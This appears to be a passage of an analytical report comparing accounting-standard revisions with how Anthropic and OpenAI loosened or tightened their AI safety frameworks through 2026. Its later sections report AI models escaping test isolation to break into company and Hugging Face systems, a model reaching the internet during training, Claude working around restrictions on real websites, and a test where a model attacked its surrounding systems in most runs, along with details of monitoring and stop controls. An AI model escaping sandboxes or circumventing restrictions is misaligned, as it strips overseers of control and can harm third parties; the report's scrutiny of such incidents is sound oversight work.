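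The FASB had predicted that managers would use their new freedom to share what they knew about future cash flows. Ramanna and Watts (2009), in *Evidence on the use of unverifiable estimates in required goodwill impairment*, could not confirm this in companies whose market values suggested that their goodwill had lost value, and found some signs of self-interest. Cowan, Dilla and Jeffrey, in *Goodwill Testing and Earnings under SFAS 142*, found that write-downs reflected economic conditions and, apparently more strongly, managers' wish to manage reported earnings. Although managers' misuse of a rule is a good argument against it, it is weak evidence of why the board adopted the rule.

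### How long to watch

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | US companies must disclose the cost of options in a footnote | Tightened, by less than the FASB had proposed |
| 2001 | FASB ends pooling and the yearly goodwill charge | Mixed |
| 2004 | US companies must count options as an expense | Tightened |
| October 2008 | IASB lets banks reclassify assets | Loosened |
| April 2009 | FASB gives companies more room to depart from market prices | Mostly loosened |
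| 2014 and 2016 | Both boards require banks to record expected losses | Tightened |
| March 2020 | Congress lets US banks postpone the expected-loss standard | Loosened temporarily |

Over 25 years, the changes went both ways, although someone who watched only from October 2008 to April 2009 would have seen two boards give way to banks. These are famous disputes, not a full count of changes, so they cannot settle whether standards have become stricter overall. They fit Dagher's cycle of loosening in booms and tightening after crashes, except that in accounting some of the loosening came during the crash, when the rules hurt most.

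A short record can easily hide such a cycle. A board could revise a standard once a year, loosening it slightly for seven years and then tightening it sharply for three, so that each cycle ends where it began. Of the ten possible runs of three consecutive revisions, five contain only loosenings and one contains only tightenings. Half of all observers with a three-year record would therefore see only loosening, although the standard has no long-term drift.

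The revisions in Zhu's main count of AI frameworks span less than two years, from October 2024 to July 2026, so they could be the loosening part of a cycle or part of a lasting drift. Even if companies later tighten their frameworks, the earlier loosenings would not become honest, just as the stock-option rule of 2004 did nothing for investors who had relied on inflated profits in the 1990s.

We also have less reason to expect a correction in AI. The FASB had wanted the stricter option rule since 1993 and was still there to propose it when Enron collapsed. An AI company that revises its own framework has no independent board ready to restore what it removed. Investors and regulators could also write better rules after accounting scandals, but that may not be possible after the worst accidents that safety frameworks are supposed to prevent.

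## Was Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment learning or erosion?

Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February 2026 was mostly strategic adaptation. The company said openly that it did not want to stop alone while its rivals carried on. It had also learned something about the limits of its tests. But two narrower changes look more like erosion, because Anthropic relaxed the rules just as its models were reaching or nearing them.

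### From version 1.0 to version 2.2

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and Anthropic promised to apply higher levels as its models became more dangerous. ASL-3, for example, mainly guards against people with modest skills and resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them later. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the pause commitment, in which Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required.

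The table is based mainly on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards fall behind | – |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Less frequent testing, fewer fixed test rules, a wider exception for rivals, a new threshold for AI research | Mostly loosened |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds, but no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
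| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers fewer kinds of insider | Loosened |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No unilateral pause; Risk Reports and a Roadmap | Mostly loosened |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight body can demand outside review | Tightened |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of weapon | Unclear |
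| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer staff see full reports, but Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Mixed |

Version 2.0 raised one of the limits on how long Anthropic could go between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It also dropped a required sixfold margin in computing power between a tested model and a dangerous one. A model that could copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation.

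Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken several of the old rules. Its latest tests had finished three days late, some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and one set was not designed to show that the required sixfold margin held. Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval between tests and dropping the margin requirement. The Associated Press described the same sequence at ageing American nuclear plants.

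These changes are more defensible than that comparison suggests. A three-day delay is a poor reason to allow three extra months, but Anthropic also found that the shorter cycle led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It could hardly have learned this without trying that schedule. It also began to track gaps like the missing techniques instead of excusing them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, nevertheless called the update a step backwards because it replaced measurable thresholds with looser descriptions.

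Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 2.0 also widened an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions. At first, the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it was enough for another developer to be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. None of the eleven headings in the changelog entry for version 2.0 mentions the wider exception.

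In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models that needed the level below. Under that commitment, it would have had to publish its ASL-4 tests once it had an ASL-3 model, and it activated ASL-3 less than two months after the change. Anthropic's reason for the change was that dangerous abilities do not come in neat levels, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade.

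Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model with ASL-3 safeguards. It changed a footnote on who the safeguards had to stop from stealing the model's weights. Previously, they had to stop all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 excluded all insiders working for a state, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

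Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. This is plausible, though a thief could publish an unguarded copy for everyone to use. The bigger problem is that nothing in the argument was new. Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, but did so in the week before the standard first applied. It did at least publish its reason and a redline showing the changes.

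### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) begins by describing the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that sentence and, by Zhu's count, loosened 56 commitments and tightened four. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

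Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when every competitor with such a model can show that it has the risks under control, in which case Anthropic must match them. Both require strong evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

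Anthropic mostly gave up commitments to future safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing its models, which it moved to the list of recommendations for the industry. It did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would have crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. Anthropic would then have had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold, at which AI would double the speed of AI progress.

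Timing like this should worry an outsider most. In Anthropic's defence, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the threshold, and version 3.0 made such reports routine. Anthropic therefore kept much of the documentation, but a commitment to report on risks is weaker than a commitment to show that they have been reduced to an acceptable level.

The main additions were Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most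 of the board, must approve the report. The Roadmap sets out safety goals with dates. Anthropic grades its own progress toward them but does not treat them as binding.

Anthropic also promised outside review of its Risk Reports, but only when a report both covers a model past the new threshold for automated research and leaves out important information. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to demand a review at other times.

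### The case for the change

Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as the result of an honest assessment of what the policy had achieved. The old rules had pushed it to build better filters against weapons advice, and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were also ambiguous, and newer models come out before such trials end.

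Anthropic had hoped to persuade governments and other companies to act by showing that a threshold had been crossed. The results were too uncertain to persuade anyone, and the US government had become more interested in competition than in safety. Some of the safeguards required at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

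In the policy, Anthropic gives most weight to competition. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also includes this remark.

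In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, instead describes the revision mainly as learning from design flaws. He had always thought of the original as a first version, and says that a voluntary pause was never one of its main goals. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and is married to its president, so he has a large stake in the company, but he had also helped invent such policies before he worked there.

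Karnofsky's best evidence is about incentives. A hard but achievable target, such as making models resist jailbreaks, led many teams to cooperate on work they would otherwise have neglected. The targets for ASL-4 and beyond worked badly. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build defences against states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that no model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky expects them to be more honest in a Risk Report, because admitting a danger no longer obliges the company to stop.

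Karnofsky also thinks people should judge each revision on its merits rather than start from a strong belief that "the mere fact of loosening previous commitments is per se bad". As a point about evidence, this is largely right, since a company that is honestly learning can also loosen its commitments several times in a row.

But a presumption against loosening also helps other people rely on a company's promises. If a company can drop a commitment whenever it judges that the commitment was a mistake, outsiders can rely on it only as far as they already trust the company's judgement. American nuclear regulators work under the opposite presumption, against new requirements for existing plants. They can still judge rules on their merits, but the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to add a requirement. Karnofsky does want some friction when a company revises its policy, but less than he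 faced with version 3.0, which he began pushing for a year before it came out.

### The case against it

Most critics complain that Anthropic made a promise, benefited from it, and then broke it. They do not think the company should have kept the promise whatever the consequences. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the rule. Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks dropping it was right.

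The critics say people relied on that promise. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses, and that they were ready to pause if they could not keep states from stealing their models. Ruben Bloom, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, says Anthropic's staff told him in 2022 that the company would not push the AI frontier forward. When it did, they pointed to the scaling policy as the reason not to worry. Habryka thinks such assurances made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic and kept critics quiet.

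Mowshowitz also objects to how the exception for rivals grew. Before version 3.0, it was for emergencies. Now Anthropic is willing to reach dangerous thresholds first, and holds back only if it is clearly ahead or others are being careful too. He adds that Anthropic had already changed some requirements "when inconvenient".

Some critics expected this, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never believed in the policy. He asks others to update so as to "not always be surprised in the same direction". This is the martingale property again. Someone who trusts a company and is disappointed every time should have trusted it less to begin with. Yudkowsky also tells people to judge his cynicism by how things end up, and not to count new promises or arguable signs of hope against it. Discounting promises is sensible, but unless he says when to judge the outcome, he can always put off counting evidence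 against his cynicism.

### Promise or draft?

The dated texts mostly support the critics. In 2023, Anthropic used the word "commit" about pausing. When it introduced version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The policy's opening sentence still expressed the same idea in May 2025.

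Employees also defended it as a commitment. While version 1.0 was in force, someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the sentence about pausing, and said the critic could not have read it. Hubinger now says he was describing what the conditions were and never claimed that they could not change. That may be what he meant, but it is a strange answer to someone who wanted to know whether the company would pause.

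Some evidence supports the other side. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky was consistent, since he publicly recommended escape clauses for companies with careless rivals in 2024, before he joined Anthropic. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky never told him the policy was binding. Karnofsky wishes the first version had given less of an impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave that impression and failed to correct it.

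A promise is still a promise when its maker reserves the right to revise it, just as a lease is still a lease when the landlord may raise the rent with notice. The year before version 3.0 is awkward for Anthropic because Karnofsky was arguing for the change from February 2025, and Anthropic reissued the policy twice that spring without warning readers that the central commitment was in doubt. Karnofsky was one adviser, and his opinion was not the company's decision, but people were choosing jobs and allies partly because of what the policy said.

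### What Anthropic could have known in 2023

From the start, Anthropic knew at least two of its reasons for removing the pause commitment, so it cannot have learned those since. In 2023, METR's first article on such policies discussed what would happen if careful companies slowed down and others rushed ahead, and version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy had an emergency exception. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it also acknowledged recognising early on that the highest safeguards might be "difficult or impossible for Anthropic to accomplish unilaterally".

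Anthropic had not expected its tests to be so ambiguous. This was real learning, and it took a laboratory trial and several generations of models. But it does not obviously support dropping the pause commitment. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments, but that is a different problem.

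The other surprise was political. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic wrote version 1.0 when interest in regulating AI was near its peak, just before the first international summit on AI safety and an American executive order. Anyone who expected that trend to continue could reasonably have hoped that governments would be enforcing the hard rules by the time they mattered. So the pause commitment was partly a bet on government regulation that did not arrive in time.

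Adaptation is therefore a better description than learning. Anthropic came to think that a unilateral pause would have greater downsides and achieve less than it had hoped, because governments were not going to make other developers stop too. It did not discover that skipping the pause would be safe. Even its view of the pause was partly a forecast, since Anthropic writes in the policy that the situation in which careful developers stop while reckless ones continue "has not yet arisen".

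Williams and Freund consider two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and stopped when the time came, but it believed it would then have lost its influence. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception for rivals, but that would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Williams and Freund prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise and explained why. Their first reaction to the new policy was negative and became more positive as they studied it, though they still think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments, such as minimum spending on the goals in its Roadmap.

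### Reports in place of a pause

Whether the new reports make up for the lost promise depends partly on whether Anthropic would ever have kept it. Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 the probability was near zero. Williams and Freund also thought a pause was unlikely. On that view, removing the promise changed little except that Anthropic no longer faces the embarrassment of breaking its word. Williams and Freund think the prospect of embarrassment was worth something, though, because a Risk Report that admits to unacceptable risk will cause less outcry than releasing a model in breach of a pledge.

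The reports have produced information that the old policy might not have. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It did not think that Anthropic's methods could confidently rule out misalignment. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports outside review and is a reason not to rely on the public report alone. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive making a similar admission about its reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

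The Roadmap has had some effect too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success when it set the goal, so the goal was not trivial. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had been met, which is why Williams and Freund compare the arrangement to a student grading his own homework.

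The reporting rules can also loosen. Version 3.0 gave all staff with regular clearance access to the full Risk Reports. Five months later, version 3.4 required Anthropic to show the full reports to at least 200 employees, and gave the rest a lightly redacted copy. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material, which is reasonable for a company worried about theft. But the change also means that fewer people could notice if the public version hid something important.

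The threshold for automated research is now important because crossing it can trigger both the compulsory outside review and the remaining promises to delay. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February 2026. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. AI can also cross it by doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. For example, if models would improve ninefold a year without AI's help, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year to meet this test.

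Anthropic added in July that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but other factors were holding overall progress steady. It explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which it has found hard to define. That may be so, but the explanation also narrows the trigger. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if correct, this claim would not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. Under the policy, Anthropic decides that by comparing progress with the fastest sustained pace achieved without much help from AI and judging whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

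The European code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, adds a check beyond the Risk Reports. It asks companies to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic may therefore still owe European regulators something close to its old promise, though it makes the initial judgement about those risks itself.

### What openness proves

Anthropic publicly defended removing its pause commitment and gave an unflattering reason, that it did not want to fall behind. This makes unconscious bias a less likely explanation, because people who are fooling themselves usually find a more comfortable story, such as that better science has shown the rule to be unnecessary. But openness does not rule out bias, since Kunda argued that biased people can build a respectable case and believe it. The argument for version 3.0 depends mostly on Anthropic's belief that the world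 is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which is a comfortable belief for its staff.

A change can also be erosion without self-deception. The American accounting board knew what it was doing when it gave up its stock-option rule in 1994, and said so. For Anthropic, the dispute is whether rivals' behaviour and governments' inaction justified dropping the promise or only made it harder to keep. They justified dropping it if a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world more dangerous, which Anthropic claims and Karnofsky thinks is likely in current politics. Anthropic's critics can fairly answer that nobody has tested this claim.

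A decision Anthropic made in November 2026 is a partial test of whether removing the commitment was learning or erosion. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 people from building models to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

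Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week delay is probably too short to count, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected much damage. The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can slow down without having promised to. But it also weakens the case for removing the promise entirely, since Anthropic was evidently able to slow down alone for a while and could perhaps have promised at least that much.

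In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wants laws to slow development and notes that the White House has called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. In February, Anthropic cited a lack of government interest as a reason for dropping its pause commitment. If that was the real reason, growing interest should lead it to restore part of what it removed. It will have a chance to do so in the new year, when it plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

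## When have companies tightened their rules or their stance on regulation?

AI companies have tightened their rules many times. Zhu counted 77 tightenings in the frameworks alone, and in the second half of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own research, partly in ways that no framework required. But most of the big tightenings followed a new law or an embarrassing incident, and those that followed incidents have mostly changed companies' practices, not their commitments.

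| Date (2026) | Tightening | In a written framework? | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Google DeepMind adds tracked capability levels | Yes | California's law; criticism of the previous version |
| May | OpenAI covers harmful manipulation again | Yes, in a separate document | New rules in California and Europe |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training and requires more monitoring | Not yet | A security breach; a model near a threshold |
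| September | OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its best models | No | A failure that its own monitors caught |
| September | AI companies sign White House commitments | No | A summer of incidents |
| October | Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | No | Unintended actions on real websites |
| November | OpenAI brings in outside assessors | No | The breach and the White House commitments |

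### Before the summer's incidents

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in April, is one of the clearest cases of a company tightening its written rules. It added "tracked capability levels" to the existing critical levels and, unlike version 3.0, tightened more existing commitments than it loosened. It came out three months before OpenAI's breach, so that incident can't explain it. But Google DeepMind was under some outside pressure, because California's law had taken effect in January and Stelling and colleagues had criticised version 3.0 in detail.

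The law is an even more likely cause of OpenAI's change in May. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the European code of practice. The risks it covers include harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The European code asks companies to assess manipulation, so OpenAI may have brought the subject back without changing its mind about how dangerous it is.

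### OpenAI's breach and the Astra finding

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume.

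On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI paused all work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, it was mostly complying with an existing rule. Its Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The requirement applies even to models OpenAI never plans to release.

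One of the few changes that made version 2 stricter was a lower Critical threshold for cyberattacks. This may also have mattered more than it seemed to in 2025, because the threshold's wording is close to how OpenAI later described Astra's abilities. Astra might have counted as Critical anyway, since there is a second way to reach the threshold.

The finding is also some evidence against motivated reasoning. OpenAI's staff, like Anthropic's, had reason to hope that no model had crossed a threshold, but they interpreted unclear results cautiously. However, the public was already watching, and telling customers that a model is extraordinarily good at hacking also advertises it.

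### What the pause cost

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

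OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, implies a larger share by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If a company has 1,000 units of computing power and uses 300 for work that it monitors, the monitoring takes another 60, or 6 per cent of the total. That is still a large, continuing demand on a company short of computing power.

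Constantin also reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. This looks like learning, because OpenAI found a particular gap and closed it with the new rule. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company stressed that it was raising its standards as models became more capable, not simply reacting to the breach.

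OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, ten days after telling the public it was on hold. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported the release on 4 September, four weeks after the first warning.

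OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company expected its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters might catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse.

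OpenAI also built a test based on the July breach, to see whether a model facing a very hard task would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but companies naturally train hard against a kind of failure they have just suffered, and the next failure may be of a different kind.

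An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether OpenAI applied a strict standard, because version 2 sets no refusal rate or other number for release. OpenAI relied on its own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. It did not use the clause about rivals, which Fortune (2025) had read as allowing it to release even a Critical model.

So OpenAI's practice became stricter even though its framework's rule for release had become looser. In line with Karnofsky's argument about incentives, the looser rule may have made it easier for OpenAI to call Astra Critical, because the company knew it might still release the model within weeks.

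### The missing rewrite

OpenAI also promised in August to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together. It does not seem to have published the new version by early December. The posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November do not include it, and the contents list of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from 17 November, still refers to the High and Critical levels in the same three areas of risk.

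Until the rewrite appears, most of the August measures are practices that OpenAI has described and can stop without editing its framework. A reader who compared only successive versions of the framework would miss this tightening, and would also miss the loosening if OpenAI dropped the monitoring next year.

OpenAI gave some indication of where the rewrite is heading in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It wrote that companies should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was working on a framework to codify this. That would tighten the rules considerably, since version 2 mostly attaches duties to models that reach a threshold. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" rather than a requirement.

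*People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November proposal by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, is harder to interpret. It argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and for requiring developers to prove their safeguards before passing each successive threshold. In a commentary of the same title, Downes (2026) objects that the proposal calls these limits "evolving", which he takes to mean that there are none. He has a point about the word, since a limit constrains little if its maker can move it whenever it gets in the way. But the requirement to prove safeguards first is an ordinary if-then commitment, and would be a real constraint if the threshold were fixed in advance. However, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the proposal specifies neither the first threshold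 nor the evidence needed to pass it.

OpenAI's rewrite could easily make the rules stricter for training and looser for release. OpenAI is writing it just as its models reach the old thresholds, and companies can remove important promises at that point, as Anthropic did in version 3.0.

### Practice without promises

OpenAI halted its work again after a model in training gained limited access to the internet on 20 September, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The new monitoring detected the access within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it found the cause and added two independent barriers.

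The monitoring worked, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the task. If the alert was in the most serious category, that was much longer than the half-hour OpenAI had described in August. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. By November, it was also monitoring all use of frontier models in research, including work without tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the safeguards had grown since August, although the company had not published its rewritten framework.

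OpenAI's practice on outside testing also differs from its written policy. It had weakened its promise of outside testing in version 2. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Few outsiders have had access like this, and it is probably worth more than the old promise was. But the programme is a pilot, and the weaker wording is still in force.

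A company can also loosen its practice without changing its written framework. In February 2025, OpenAI listed its preparedness team, which forecast and measured catastrophic risks, among the ways it kept its commitments. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded this team at the end of July, weeks after the breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and then added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

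The two accounts partly agree. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI replied that research leaders for each area report to its head of safety. The dispute is partly about whether that arrangement is still a team. Constantin worries that no single team now has a view of all the risks, while OpenAI could answer that the head of safety does. If the Financial Times is right, OpenAI weakened one part of its safety work in the same weeks that it strengthened others.

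Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by American government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but in October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

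Anthropic's suspension is strict, since it covers every internal evaluation and not just the ones that went wrong. It also came late. Anthropic began reviewing its records after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, and between 30 July and 9 September it reported four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had some reason for a narrower fix at first, because a misconfiguration had connected those tests to the internet. A company that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would also have been less likely to look for these cases and publish them. But Anthropic announced the October incidents and the suspension together, so outsiders cannot tell how long it waited to act.

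### What companies ask of governments

OpenAI's stance on regulation has become stricter. It has asked California to strengthen a law it had opposed. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to enact safety and security requirements quickly and cites OpenAI's own breach as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has backed independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation.

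A new stance may reflect learning, but strategic adaptation explains it at least as well. By August, OpenAI had taken on monitoring and delays that its rivals might not have to, and a law would impose similar burdens on all of them. George Stigler's point about licences also applies, since a large company may welcome rules that a smaller one can't afford to follow. The laws may still be good, but asking for one is weaker evidence that a company has changed its views than accepting a burden its rivals don't share.

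Anthropic has long presented itself as a supporter of regulation, but in October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already there. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

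It is unusually clear that publicity caused this tightening. Anthropic circulated the text privately and promised to change it after Politico published it. The wording may have been a drafting mistake, and a modest bill that passes can do more good than a strict one that fails. But nothing suggests that Anthropic would have changed the wording that month if it had stayed private.

The White House commitments are voluntary as well. AI companies signed them with President Trump on 29 September as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Outsiders can check those promises, unlike a commitment to "adequate safeguards". But all six companies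 made them at the government's request, so they are better evidence of what the government wanted than of what each company had learned.

### Learning or scrutiny?

A company that is honestly learning must tighten its rules sharply when it gets bad news, and OpenAI did. That is evidence against the simple view that its rules only erode. But a company that had learned nothing and only wanted to calm regulators, customers and its own staff would have done much the same, just as accounting boards tightened their standards after scandals.

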